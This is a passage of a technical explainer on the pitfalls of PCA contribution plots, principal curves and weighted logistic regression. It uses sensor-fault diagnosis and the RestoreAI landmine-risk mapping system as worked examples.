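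A larger fault in A would multiply every bar by the same factor, so B's would still be the tallest. If A read 49 degrees too high, for example, every bar would be 100 times as tall. In *Reconstruction-based contribution for process monitoring* (2009), Alcala and Qin showed that ordinary contributions can point to the wrong sensor even when a single sensor has a large fault. They proposed correcting one sensor at a time, by whatever amount reduces the SPE most, and using the size of that reduction as the height of the sensor's bar.

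This means dividing each sensor's ordinary contribution by the share of its own fault that stays in its own difference. For A that share is only 13/49, because the common component absorbs most of a fault in A. For B it is 40/49 and for C 45/49. After the division, A has the tallest bar, as the table shows. The last two rows describe another case, in which A is healthy but B and C both read 4.9 degrees too high.

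| Fault and type of bar | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads high: ordinary contribution | 1.69 | 3.24 | 1.44 |
| A reads high: reconstruction-based | 6.37 | 3.97 | 1.57 |
| B and C read high: ordinary contribution | 9.00 | 11.56 | 15.21 |
| B and C read high: reconstruction-based | 33.92 | 14.16 | 16.56 |

With two faulty sensors, the remedy gives the tallest bar to A, the healthy thermometer. High readings from B and C look almost the same as a hot plant in which A reads 11.3 degrees too low, so correcting A alone removes most of the SPE. The ordinary plot happens to get this case right, but *Large Multistream Data Analytics for Monitoring and Diagnostics in Manufacturing Systems*, a 2018 paper on diagnosing faults, notes that ordinary plots aren't guaranteed to be right about multiple faults either. So an operator who doesn't know how many sensors have failed can't know which plot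 to trust.

The remedy has other limits. Healthy sensors still get bars, though shorter ones. With two sensors and one component, the two bars are always equal, so the plot can't show which sensor is faulty. The guarantee holds exactly only when the fault is the only departure from normal, and approximately when the fault is much larger than ordinary variation. *ABIGX* (2023) adds that most methods of this family consider each variable separately, which could become a serious problem in nonlinear models.

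### A faulty airspeed sensor

How often this matters with real equipment depends on the sensors and the fault. In *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis*, Cartocci, Costante and colleagues (2022) tested contribution methods on recordings from 18 sensors on a Tecnam P92 light aircraft cruising under automatic control. They fitted PCA to five flights and kept 14 components, which accounted for at least 98 percent of the variance. They then added a constant error to the airspeed readings from four other flights and counted how often the airspeed sensor had the largest contribution.

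The plot of ordinary SPE contributions pointed to the faulty sensor only 29 to 34 percent of the time, for errors of 1, 2 and 3 metres per second. Picking one of the 18 sensors at random would be right 6 percent of the time, so the plot did better than chance, but it usually pointed to a healthy sensor. Ordinary T-squared contributions did worse, and were right less than 1 percent of the time for the smallest error.

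The reconstruction-based version of the SPE was right 22 percent of the time for an error of 1 metre per second, 65 percent for an error of 2 and 90 percent for an error of 3. For the 1-metre-per-second error, the ordinary version was right more often. That error is about the same size as the model's own errors, so the guarantee for large faults does not apply.

Adding readings from the previous second to the model greatly improved the results. The reconstruction-based T-squared version was then right 87 percent of the time for the smallest error and more than 99 percent for the larger ones. Cartocci and colleagues also tried accumulating evidence over time. At each reading, ten times a second, the sensor with the largest contribution gained 0.01 points and every other sensor lost 0.005. The program declared a fault only when a sensor reached 0.2. For an error of 0.75 metres per second, this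 raised the share of correct answers from about 67 to 94 percent.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic for an operator in a control room. The test assumed that the program noticed the fault immediately, left out take-off and landing, and reported results for only one sensor. Still, the filter suggests that it is sensible, with any contribution plot, to wait and see whether the same sensor stays on top. Waiting wouldn't correct the error in the thermometer example, though, because B's bar would stay the tallest for as long as the fault in A lasted. Somebody would have to check A with another instrument to catch it.

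### What the loadings mean

In a minefield, the only variables are metres east and metres north, so the loadings give a compass direction. In a plant, a component with loadings of 6/7, 3/7 and 2/7 on three thermometers means that their readings tend to rise and fall together. An engineer may reasonably call it "heater output", but that name is a guess about the cause. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, point out that principal components describe the variance in the data and may not match the factors that produced it.

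One reason is that the components must be at right angles to each other, even when the real causes are not. If two equal rows of mines cross at their midpoints at an angle of 40 degrees, the first component runs halfway between them, across ground where there may be no mines. The second runs at right angles to the first and doesn't follow either row.

The sign of a component is also arbitrary. Reversing the signs of both loadings of the mine line, to −0.887 and −0.462, describes the same line in the opposite direction. This can't affect RestoreAI, which uses lengths without signs. In a control room, however, refitting the model after maintenance could reverse a chart, so that a rising curve would mean a cooler plant instead of a hotter one.

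The line also depends on the units. Deminers record finds in degrees of longitude and latitude, and at 48 degrees north, in Ukraine, a degree of longitude is only about two thirds as long as a degree of latitude. If PCA were run on the raw degrees of the six finds, the line would lie at 36 degrees on a map in metres instead of 45.7. Kischelewski and colleagues avoid this by converting the coordinates to metres first. A plant's pressures and temperatures have no common unit, so engineers usually rescale every sensor to the same variance, as Cartocci and colleagues did. This choice also affects the result, because it gives a sensor that records mostly noise as much variance as one that follows the process.

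A component's direction also becomes unstable when two eigenvalues are close. Four finds at the corners of a square with 10-metre sides have the same variance in every direction, so the first component has no defined direction. Moving one corner find outwards by a metre east produces a line at about 21 degrees, while moving it a metre north instead produces one at about 69 degrees.

Climate researchers, who use PCA to find recurring patterns in maps of air pressure, regularly see components swap places. In *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, Shields, DeSantis and colleagues studied two pressure patterns over the Southern Hemisphere whose shares of the variance differ by only about one percentage point in a reconstruction of past weather. In repeated runs of climate models, the second component in one run often matched the third in another.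 This happened in none of the runs of one model and in 93 percent of the runs of another, although the researchers caution that the percentages depend heavily on which runs they include. A chart labelled "component 2" could therefore show a different pattern after a refit.

Loadings can also go out of date. Shields and colleagues recalculated the main pressure patterns over the North Atlantic for overlapping 100-year periods in three simulations that ran from 1850 to 2100. The leading pattern stayed much the same, with a correlation above 0.8 in at least 88 percent of comparisons between periods, but the third pattern's correlation was that high in only 30 to 44 percent. A plant changes as its equipment ages, so engineers have a similar reason to check whether loadings from last year's data still describe normal operation.

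### Waves that come from the method

PCA artefacts can be hard to recognise when they look like discoveries. In the 1970s Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues began to use PCA to map human genetic variation across continents, and read the maps' gradients and waves as traces of particular migrations. Novembre and Stephens showed in *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (2008) that such shapes appear whenever genetic similarity simply declines with distance.

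They simulated populations on a square grid that exchanged migrants at a constant rate in all directions, and there was no great migration. The first two components were perpendicular gradients. The third usually looked like a saddle, and the fourth like a mound or a bowl. In ten simulations, about ten of the 45 possible pairs had similar maps of the first two components, although the simulated histories were independent.

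If populations stand at equal intervals along a line and their covariance depends only on the distance between them, every diagonal of the covariance matrix contains a single repeated number. The eigenvectors of a large matrix of this kind are close to sine waves, with more turns in each successive component. When a researcher plots a component that rises from one end of the line to the other against one that separates the middle from the ends, the points form a horseshoe. Novembre and Stephens found this shape in real data from greenish warblers, birds that live in a ring around the Tibetan Plateau.

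The same thing can happen with sensors. Suppose three thermometers stand in a row, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours and 0.64 between the two ends. PCA on the correlations gives a first component in which all three move together, accounting for 83 percent of the variance. In the second, with 12 percent, one end rises while the other falls, and in the third the middle moves against both ends. An engineer might interpret the second component as heat flowing back and forth along the row, but it appears only because nearby thermometers have similar readings.

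Smooth changes over time have a similar effect. Dyer and Kording describe Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), which found oscillating components in signals that were merely smooth or shifted in time. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the case of shifted signals. If several nerve cells respond with the same pulse at slightly different moments, each response is approximately the pulse plus a small multiple of its rate of change. That rate is positive while the pulse rises and negative while it falls, so PCA returns it as a separate component that looks like a wave. Sensors along a pipe should produce the same pattern when a surge of warm water reaches them one after another.

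PCA can make random movement look orderly. A random walk is a path in which every step is random, and *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) derived the shape of such a path after PCA when it has very many dimensions. Along the *k*th component, the path follows a cosine with *k* half-cycles, and plotting one component against another gives a smooth, looping curve. A simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the formula. If a plant's sensors all drift at random over several months, a plot of the first two components may therefore show a smooth bend that operators could mistake for a meaningful pattern.

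Testing the components on new data can expose this. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017) fitted PCA to the first half of a random walk, where one component held most of the variance. It then applied the same components to the second half, where the first component's dominance largely disappeared. Evidence from outside PCA is another safeguard. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) tracked neural networks during training and treated a turning point in its PCA plots as meaningful only because a separate measure of the networks' errors showed the same trend. A plant operator could similarly check whether a maintenance record or a second instrument shows a change at the time of the bend.

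## Principal curves: when the line bends

A row of mines that follows a road or a riverbank bends with it, and a straight line through a bent row misses most of the mines. For example, five mines found at (0, 0), (30, 21), (60, 28), (90, 21) and (120, 0), in metres east and north of a marker post, lie on a shallow arc. PCA draws a line due east through them, 14 metres north of the post, and misses three of the five by 14 metres. The line still accounts for 93 percent of the variance, so that figure would not reveal the bend.

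Two of the three versions of RestoreAI replace the straight line with a principal curve, which can follow the arc. Unlike a straight line, a principal curve requires a choice about how sharply it may bend. This choice matters most beyond the last find, where a deminer has nothing to check the curve against.

### Every point is an average

Hastie and Stuetzle (1989), in *Principal Curves*, defined a principal curve as a smooth curve that does not cross itself and that passes through the middle of the data in a precise sense. Take any point on the curve and collect all the data that are closer to it than to any other point on the curve. The average of those data must be the point itself. In symbols:

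f(λ) = E[X | λ_f(X) = λ]

Here λ is a position along the curve, such as the distance in metres from one end, and f(λ) is the place on the map at that position. X is a random data point, λ_f(X) is the position on the curve closest to it, and E stands for the average. Statisticians call a curve with this property self-consistent.

The definition extends PCA. In *Principal Curves and Surfaces* (1984), the thesis that preceded the paper, Hastie proved that any straight principal curve is a principal component.

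The algorithm for finding such a curve alternates between projecting and averaging:

1. Start with the first principal component.
2. For each data point, find the closest position on the current curve.
3. Move each point of the curve to the average of the data that project onto it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average squared distance between the data and the curve hardly changes.

This works in theory for a probability distribution, which has plenty of data at every position. *Principal Graphs and Manifolds* (2008) points out that in a finite data set, a typical position has one data point or none. The five finds in the arc project onto five different positions on the PCA line, so the average at each position is the find itself, and step 3 would only connect the finds. The resulting curve would fit perfectly, but the same procedure would fit five randomly scattered mines just as well.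 Hastie and Stuetzle therefore used a smoother, which also averages over neighbouring positions.

### One pass over five finds

The simplest smoother averages each find with its immediate neighbours along the line. The first and last finds have only one neighbour each.

| Find | Position along the PCA line | Average with neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (15, 10.5) |
| (30, 21) | 30 | (30, 16.3) |
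| (60, 28) | 60 | (60, 23.3) |
| (90, 21) | 90 | (90, 16.3) |
| (120, 0) | 120 | (105, 10.5) |

Joining the five averages gives a curve that bends the right way but not far enough. It rises 13 metres from its ends to its middle, while the finds rise 28. It passes within 5 metres of the three middle finds, closer than the straight line did. But it is too short, so the two outer finds are now 18 metres from it instead of 14. The sum of squared distances increases from 686 to 734 square metres. The next pass would project the finds onto this new curve and average again.

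Hastie proved that no step can increase the average squared distance when the averages are exact. The example shows that the proof doesn't carry over to a smoother. Hastie and Stuetzle used better smoothers, which fit short lines or polynomials to neighbouring points and so distort the ends less than the one in the example. But nobody has proved that their version for finite data converges. Hastie noted that even with exact averages, the algorithm might switch back and forth between curves that are equally close to the data, although he never found a case. *Learning and Design of Principal Curves* (Kégl, Krzyzak and colleagues, 2000) mentions another obstacle. The averaging step can produce a curve with corners, but the definition requires a smooth one. The paper adds that extensive tests have revealed no problems in practice. A deminer has more reason to worry about the smoothing than about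 these corners.

### How smoothing decides the shape

A smoother flattens the curve's bends if it averages over a long stretch and follows every point if it averages over a short one. Hastie demonstrated this with 100 points scattered around a circle of radius 5. The typical distance from the points to the starting line was 3.43, and after eight passes with a wide averaging window it had fallen only to 1.60. The program then narrowed the window, and on the next pass over the same points the distance dropped to 0.97, about the size of the random scatter Hastie had added.

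Smoothing pulls a curve towards the inside of a bend. A second error pushes it outwards, because points scattered evenly around a bend have an average slightly outside it. Hastie found that the two errors partly cancel. Kégl and colleagues describe how Banfield and Raftery later reduced the bias in a method that used closed principal curves to trace the outlines of ice floes in satellite images.

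Choosing the amount of smoothing by finding the curve closest to the data does not generally work, because a principal curve does not generally minimise the squared distance to them. *Representing complex data using localized principal components with application to astronomical data* (2007) explains that under fairly general conditions it is a saddle point, where some small changes to the curve increase the distance and others reduce it. So a slightly different curve usually fits better, and a search for the closest fit keeps adding bends. According to *Monotone Curve Estimation via Convex Duality* (2025), Gerber and Whitaker tried to fix this in 2013 by replacing the squared distance with a measure that principal curves do minimise locally.

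Sometimes the purpose of the curve determines how smooth it should be. Hastie and Stuetzle applied their method to the Stanford Linear Collider, which used about 950 magnets to bend beams of electrons and positrons. Some of the magnets had ended up out of place, so the beams had to turn too sharply. The engineers realised that they could move the magnets onto a sufficiently smooth arc through the middle of the existing positions, rather than restore the planned ones. They knew how sharply a beam could turn, so they could judge how smooth the arc had to be. A deminer seldom has such knowledge about a row of mines, unless the row follows a road or a trench that is still visible.

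### The curves that RestoreAI draws

Kischelewski and colleagues use smoothing splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. They limit the polynomials to degree two to avoid unrealistically complex patterns, so each piece is part of a parabola or a straight line. If a cluster has only two finds, the program uses degree one and draws a straight line.

The smoothness setting of 5, 10 or 25 metres is the farthest the curve may lie from any find in the cluster. The straight line through the five finds in the arc lies up to 14 metres from them, so it would satisfy a setting of 25 but not 10 or 5. Kischelewski and colleagues chose the setting by search speed in the training fields, as they did the clustering radius. The best setting was 5 metres for the ordinary curved version and 25 for the version that also uses expert estimates of risk. The ordinary version would therefore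 have to bend its line through the arc, while the version with expert estimates could leave it nearly straight.

There is no simple formula for the distance from a tile to a spline, so the program places anchor points every 25 metres along the curve and measures from the middle of the tile to the nearest anchor. This approximation is worst close to the curve, where a deminer who checked the distance with a ruler would get a different answer from the program. If the middle of a tile lies on a straight stretch of the curve, halfway between two anchors, the program records a distance of 12.5 metres instead of zero. For a tile 30 metres from the curve, the error is at most about 2.5 metres. Progress along the curve is also approximate, because the program measures it by adding up the steps of about 25 metres between anchors.

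The maps showed that the curves mostly covered the clusters well, but the more serious problem was that some were extremely tight and did not lead towards other clusters when extended. Kischelewski and colleagues suggest this may be why the curved version searched no better than the straight one, which surprised them because many of the rows in their data do bend. The version with the 25-metre setting found similar patterns, so a looser fit would probably not be enough to fix this. The researchers propose penalising tightness directly in future versions.

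A more flexible method can also simply add nothing to PCA's results. In *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction Methods in Climate Data Analysis*, Ross (2008) applied three other nonlinear methods to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and concluded that they added no information beyond what PCA had provided.

### Past the last find

RestoreAI predicts where the next mines are, so it extends each curve well beyond the mines already found. During training, the anchor points extend up to 1,000 metres in each direction from the centre. After training, they stop where the predicted risk on the curve falls below 5 percent.

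Two curves that look alike among the finds can separate quickly beyond them. A parabola passes exactly through the five finds in the arc, and a circle with a radius of 78 metres passes within a metre of all of them. Nobody could choose between the two from the map, but 100 metres beyond the last find, measured along each curve, they are 54 metres apart, which is more than two tiles. At 200 metres they are 188 metres apart, and the circle is heading back west.

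A straight line can also point the wrong way, but its error grows more slowly. If its direction is wrong by a small angle θ, in radians, then at a distance *d* it is off by about

θ*d*

A curve can have the same error in direction. It can also have the wrong curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that matches the bend. An error of κ in the curvature adds a sideways error of roughly

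½κ*d*²

as long as the curve has not turned far. Doubling the distance doubles the first error and quadruples the second. The finds also give less information about curvature than about direction. Two finds are enough to determine a direction, but it takes at least three to show a bend, and a small error in the position of one of them can change it considerably.

Parabolas have another drawback for guiding a search, because both arms turn towards the same side. In the example, the PCA line continues east and west. By 200 metres beyond the last find, the eastern arm of the parabola runs 68 degrees south of east, and the western arm is its mirror image. If the soldiers laid another row further east along the same front, a team following the straight line might reach it, but a team following the parabola would head south from either end. A tighter bend makes the arms turn sooner, which may well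 be what happened to RestoreAI's tight curves, since a degree-two piece continued past the last find is a parabola.

Tight curves can also give neighbouring tiles very different features. On the inside of a bend, two neighbouring tiles may be closest to different arms of the curve. Their distances from the curve will be similar, but their progress along it may differ by a hundred metres or more. This can't happen with a straight line, because neighbouring tiles always have similar progress along it.

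A deminer can check the curve only where there are finds, so a map should mark the last find and draw the rest of the curve as, for example, a dashed line. A dashed section that doubles back towards the cluster would be a good reason for an override.

### Limiting the length and adding new finds

Kégl and colleagues proposed a different definition, partly because nobody had proved that Hastie and Stuetzle's principal curves exist for every reasonable distribution of data. Proofs covered only special cases, such as distributions that are the same in every direction from a centre. In the new definition, the user sets a maximum length, and the principal curve is the curve within that length that has the smallest average squared distance from the data. Without a limit, a curve could wind back and forth until it passed arbitrarily close to all of the data. Kégl and colleagues proved that, with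 a limit, a best curve always exists if the data have a finite variance. There may be more than one best curve, and a best curve may have corners or cross itself.

They also proved that a chain of straight segments fitted to a sample can approximate the best curve. If the number of segments grows with the cube root of the number of data points, the upper bound on the extra error shrinks at the same rate, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data. Their practical algorithm starts with a piece of the first principal component and adds one corner at a time, moving all the corners after each addition.

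A length in metres is easier to discuss with a deminer than a smoothing factor. For the five finds in the arc, a limit of 135 metres is just enough for a curve to pass through all of them. But Kégl and colleagues acknowledge that their theory offers little guidance on choosing the length, which depends on the application. A length limit also may not prevent tight bends, because a short curve can have a sharp corner. Penalising curvature, as Kischelewski and colleagues suggest, addresses tight bends more directly.

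To avoid refitting every curve, Kischelewski and colleagues also suggest the sequential principal curves of Li and Guedj, which can extend an existing curve along new finds as clearance continues. A curve that changes mainly near the latest find could also be easier for a deminer to follow than one that changes shape everywhere after each update. But a bad bend from the first few finds could persist, so the program would still need to refit the whole curve from time to time.

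Both methods assume that the right finds are already in the cluster. Stanford and Raftery (2000) dropped that assumption in work that *On principal curves with a length constraint* (2017) lists as an application. Their method, principal-curve clustering with noise, suits data such as the aerial images of minefields that Raftery had worked on earlier. It assigns each point to one of several curves or to random background noise, refits the curves, and repeats. It chooses the number of curves and the amount of smoothing together, using a score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity.

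This could help where two rows cross, because the method can assign the finds to two curves, whereas RestoreAI would draw only one. However, a score of this kind needs enough points to distinguish one explanation from another, and five or six finds are probably too few.

### Is a curve on a map a black box?

Li, Mei and Hu (2014), in *Unsupervised Ranking of Multi-Attribute Objects Based on Principal Curves*, call the usual principal curves a "black-box". They argue that most methods build a chain of straight segments and then smooth it, which leaves no explicit formula for the curve. Nobody can say in advance how many numbers describe it or what each one means. A straight line, by contrast, has a short formula with one weight for each variable.

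Their alternative is a cubic Bézier curve, a type of curve that designers use in drawing software. Four points determine it:

f(*s*) = (1 − *s*)³**p**₀ + 3(1 − *s*)²*s***p**₁ + 3(1 − *s*)*s*²**p**₂ + *s*³**p**₃

As *s* goes from 0 to 1, the curve leaves **p**₀ in the direction of **p**₁ and arrives at **p**₃ from the direction of **p**₂. Anyone who knows the four points can sketch it. Li and colleagues used such a curve to rank 171 countries by income, life expectancy, infant mortality and tuberculosis. Their curve accounted for 90 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent for an earlier, less explicit curve, so in this case the curve with the simpler description also fit better.

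The objection is strong for data like these. No single picture can show a curve through four variables, so people need the formula to know what the curve does. The same is true of a process plant with 18 sensors. Minefield data have only two variables, so the drawing on the map shows the whole curve. A deminer can measure a tile's distance from the curve without a formula, though the anchor points introduce a small error.

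RestoreAI's curves are also more explicit than the ones Li and colleagues criticise. A single piece of degree two takes six numbers, three for each coordinate, compared with eight for a Bézier curve on a map and three for a straight line. The spline may have several pieces, though, and a deminer cannot tell how many from the smoothness setting. Li and colleagues restrict the Bézier curve's four points so that every variable moves in one direction along it, which makes sense for a ranking. But the restricted curve could not follow the five finds in the arc, which run first north and then south.

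The map does not show how the program computed the curve, and hardly anyone would work through the repeated projections and spline fits by hand. A map with only one curve also does not show the effect of the smoothness setting. Drawing the curves for 5, 10 and 25 metres together would show this effect without any mathematics. The setting hardly matters where the three curves stay close together, but where they separate, the direction of the search depends on a number that the researchers tuned on two other minefields.

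## Logistic regression: how a distance becomes a stated risk

RestoreAI uses logistic regression to turn a tile's distance from the line and its progress along it into a stated risk that the tile holds a mine. The regression has only three weights, but the stated risk is harder to interpret because RestoreAI fits the regression to records in which every mine counts many times over. A tile marked 50 percent probably has a 3 percent chance or less of holding a mine.

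### From odds to a weighted sum

A probability must lie between 0 and 1, but a weighted sum of distances can be any number. Logistic regression gets round this by working with odds. The odds of an event are its probability *p* divided by the probability of its absence, so a risk of 75 percent means odds of 3. Odds have no upper limit, and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, has no lower limit either. At 50 percent the log-odds are zero. The model assumes that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features:

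ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁γ + β₂δ

Here γ is a tile's progress along the line and δ its distance from the line, both in metres. The intercept β₀ is the log-odds where both features are zero, at the middle of the cluster. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ are the changes in log-odds for one more metre of progress or distance, with the other feature held fixed. Solving for the probability gives

*p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(β₀ + β₁γ + β₂δ)</sup>)

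The program fits the model by finding the three numbers that make the training records most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to what the deminers found. A mine in a tile with a calculated risk of 1 percent lowers this total by 4.6, while a mine in a tile at 50 percent lowers it by only 0.7, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the weights.

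### Six estimates from demining experts

Experts can supply the three numbers too, although few people think in log-odds. Kischelewski and colleagues therefore ask for distances. An expert estimates how far along the line the risk stays at 90, 75 and 50 percent, and how far away from the line. After consulting people in demining, they used these figures:

| Risk | Log-odds | Metres along the line | Metres away from the line |
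|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 100 | 50 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 200 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 500 | 250 |

The distances along the line are for tiles on the line itself, and the distances away from it are for tiles level with the middle of the cluster. Any two rows are enough to determine the equation, so the three rows give three different equations:

| Rows used | Intercept | Per metre along | Per metre away | Result for the remaining row |
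|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 75% | 3.30 | −0.0110 | −0.0220 | 10% instead of 50% |
| 90% and 50% | 2.75 | −0.0055 | −0.0110 | 84% instead of 75% |
| 75% and 50% | 1.83 | −0.0037 | −0.0073 | 81% instead of 90% |

Kischelewski and colleagues take the solution with the median intercept:

log-odds = 2.75 − 0.0055γ − 0.0110δ

For a tile 200 metres along the line, this gives log-odds of 2.75 − 1.10 = 1.65, or a risk of 84 percent. The experts had estimated 75 percent. They described a risk that drops quickly over the first 200 metres and slowly over the next 300, but in this model every metre changes the log-odds by the same amount, so the model cannot match all of their estimates. The weights alone don't reveal this mismatch, and finding it requires comparing the model's results with the original estimates.

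A different feature, such as the logarithm of the distance, could reduce the conflict by following the three estimates more closely. But the logarithm is undefined on the line, where the distance is zero.

### A fixed factor on the odds

If two tiles differ only in that one is a metre further from the line, their log-odds differ by β₂. A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the odds of the further tile are e<sup>β₂</sup> times those of the nearer one. This factor is the odds ratio. In the experts' equation, the odds ratio for 100 metres is e<sup>−1.10</sup>, or about one third.

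Martínez (2021), in *A New Look at the Odds Ratio in Logistic Regression*, works through this algebra for yes-or-no features and shows that the ratio is the same whatever constant values the other features have. The same holds for distances, so moving 100 metres away from the line divides the odds by three both at the middle of the cluster and 400 metres along the line. When both distances change, the factors multiply, so a tile 200 metres along and 100 metres away has one ninth of the odds at the middle.

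The factor applies to the odds and not to the risk, as these tiles level with the middle of the cluster show:

| Metres from the line | Log-odds | Odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.75 | 15.6 | 94% |
| 100 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 84% |
| 200 | 0.55 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 300 | −0.55 | 0.58 | 37% |
| 400 | −1.65 | 0.19 | 16% |
| 500 | −2.75 | 0.06 | 6% |

The first 100 metres lower the risk by 10 percentage points and the third 100 metres by 27. A deminer who heard that the odds fall to a third might expect the risk to drop from 94 to 31 percent, but it drops to 84 percent. At low risks, odds and risk are nearly the same, so odds of 0.06 mean a risk of about 6 percent.

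### Each feature's share of a prediction

Because the log-odds are a sum, a program can also split a single prediction into a contribution from each input. A tile 300 metres along the line and 100 metres away from it has log-odds of 2.75 − 1.65 − 1.10 = 0, so its risk is 50 percent. Relative to a tile at the middle of the cluster, progress contributes −1.65 and distance −1.10, so progress appears to matter more.

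Compared with a tile 600 metres along and 300 metres away, where the risk is 2 percent, the same tile gets +1.65 from progress and +2.20 from distance, so distance now appears to matter more. Both calculations are correct, because each share is a coefficient multiplied by the difference from a reference tile. A display that omits the reference tile therefore gives the operator incomplete information. For a deminer deciding between two tiles, the most useful reference for one is probably the other. The shares then add up to the exact difference between the two log-odds.

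### From standard deviations back to metres

The versions of RestoreAI without expert estimates don't use metres when they fit the regression. They first standardise each feature by subtracting its mean *m* and dividing by its standard deviation *s*, a measure of how widely the values spread. A coefficient then describes the effect of one standard deviation instead of one metre. To get back to metres, divide it by *s*. The intercept changes as well, because zero now stands for an average tile and no longer for the middle of the cluster:

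coefficient per metre = β/*s*

intercept in metres = β₀ − β₁*m*₁/*s*₁ − β₂*m*₂/*s*₂

Suppose the training tiles have an average progress of 600 metres with a standard deviation of 400, and an average distance of 300 metres with a standard deviation of 200. With both variables standardised, the experts' equation would have an intercept of −3.85 and two coefficients of −2.20. Dividing each coefficient by its variable's standard deviation gives −0.0055 per metre along the line and −0.0110 per metre away from it. The standardised coefficients are equal even though a metre away from the line lowers the log-odds twice as much as a metre along it, so a program meant for deminers should print the per-metre weights.

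### Expert estimates as a starting point

The Bayesian version of RestoreAI combines the experts' equation with the records. It starts with a prior for each of the three numbers, which is a probability distribution over its plausible values before any data are used. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a set of values by the probability of the records under those values. The result, the posterior, favours values that were plausible beforehand and fit the records well. It has no exact formula here, so the program draws many samples from it, calculates the risk for each one and uses the average. The samples also show how uncertain the risk is, but a map of averages doesn't show that uncertainty.

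Kischelewski and colleagues centre the priors on the median solution and set their widths to the standard deviation of the three solutions. For the intercept this is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the formula. The width measures how badly the estimates fit the model, not how unsure the experts are. If the experts had placed the 75 percent risk at 300 and 150 metres, instead of 200 and 100, the three solutions would have been identical. The priors would then have had zero width, and no amount of data could have changed them.

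The priors also allow only negative coefficients, so the risk can only fall with distance. They rule out a negative intercept, so the calculated risk at the middle of every cluster is at least 50 percent.

The equation printed for this step gives the log-odds as −β₀ − β₁γ and −β₀ − β₂δ, with the opposite signs from the rest of the paper. If these are the log-odds of a mine, the experts' estimates produce an intercept of −2.75 and positive coefficients, which the priors rule out. The equation agrees with the main model if it gives the log-odds of a clear tile, which is probably what Kischelewski and colleagues meant. Someone who rebuilt the system from this equation alone could produce a map on which the risk rises with distance from the mines.

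### Counting each mine 30 or 90 times

Only about 4 percent of the tiles in the two training fields contained a mine. An ordinary fit to such data gives nearly every tile a low risk, so Kischelewski and colleagues count each tile with a mine 30 or 90 times as heavily as a clear tile in training, depending on the version.

The effect is easiest to see with 31 tiles that all have the same position relative to a line. If one of them holds a mine, the risk is 1 in 31, or about 3 percent. Counting that mine 30 times gives 30 mines and 30 clear tiles, so the fitted risk is 50 percent. In general, a weight of *w* multiplies the odds by *w*, which adds ln *w* to the intercept: 3.4 for a weight of 30 and 4.5 for a weight of 90. Dividing the stated odds by the weight reverses the effect. The following figures are calculations from the weights and not results that Kischelewski and colleagues report:

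| Stated risk | Corrected for a weight of 30 | Corrected for a weight of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 3% | 1% |
| 75% | 9% | 3% |
| 90% | 23% | 9% |
| 99% | 77% | 52% |

The correction is exact only if the model is well specified, meaning that the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the two features. Otherwise the weighting also shifts the coefficients, and the table is only a rough guide. Even the corrected risks may be too high, because the training data count mines and not mined tiles. The 166 mines lay in only about 100 tiles, so the odds for a whole tile would be about 1.7 times too high even without weighting.

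A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20 percent of the tiles with a stated risk of 20 percent should hold a mine. Checking this requires counting the mines at each level of stated risk in a field that the program did not learn from. Reading the fitted parameters cannot replace this check, because in a well-specified model the weighting leaves both coefficients unchanged, and an intercept that is 3.4 too high cannot be recognized as wrong from its value alone.

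With a single line, poor calibration does not harm the search, because multiplying all the odds by 30 leaves the tiles in the same order and the virtual deminer uses only that order. Calibration matters more when someone uses the percentage itself. For instance, RestoreAI ends each principal curve where the stated risk on it falls below 5 percent. With a coefficient of −0.0055 per metre, a weight of 30 moves that point about 620 metres further out. If officials used the map to judge the risk left in 100 tiles at 5 percent each, they would expect five mines, but the corrected figure is about 0.2.

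Overstated risks can also lead teams to distrust the map. A team that searches 31 tiles marked as 50 percent risk and finds one mine has good reason to stop believing the map, including the parts that rank the ground correctly.

The experts' own estimates also look far too high as risks for single tiles. Their equation gives a risk of at least 50 percent everywhere inside a diamond 1,000 metres long and 500 metres wide around the middle of a straight cluster. That area contains 400 tiles, so more than 200 of them should hold mines. The two training fields together had only about 100 mined tiles out of nearly 2,600, spread over many clusters. The experts may have been answering a different question, such as how likely the row is to continue that far. Asking them how many tiles out of 100 at a given distance would hold a mine might produce more realistic numbers.

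### Several lines, one tile

A field usually has several clusters, each with its own line, so each tile gets several risks. RestoreAI combines them with the formula

*P* = 1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)…(1 − *P*ₘ)

where *P*₁ to *P*ₘ are the risks from the *m* clusters. This would be the chance that at least one of several independent events happens, like the chance of at least one head in several coin tosses. Two stated risks of 50 percent combine to 75 percent. If a program first corrected each of them for a weight of 30, the result would be 1 − (30/31)², or about 6 percent. For a weight of 90 it would be about 2 percent.

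The weighting can now change the order of the tiles too. Suppose tile A is near one line and has a stated risk of 80 percent, while tile B lies between two lines and gets 60 percent from each. The rule gives B a total of 84 percent, so the deminer goes there first. Corrected for a weight of 30, A has a risk of 12 percent and B has 9, so the deminer should have started with A. The program has to correct each risk before combining them, because correcting the total afterwards keeps B ahead.

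The independence assumption is also doubtful. If DBSCAN splits one long row into two clusters, their lines nearly coincide and both give a high risk to the same tiles. Both risks come from the same evidence, but the rule treats them as independent. A smaller clustering radius could therefore raise the stated risk from 50 to 75 percent without any new find.

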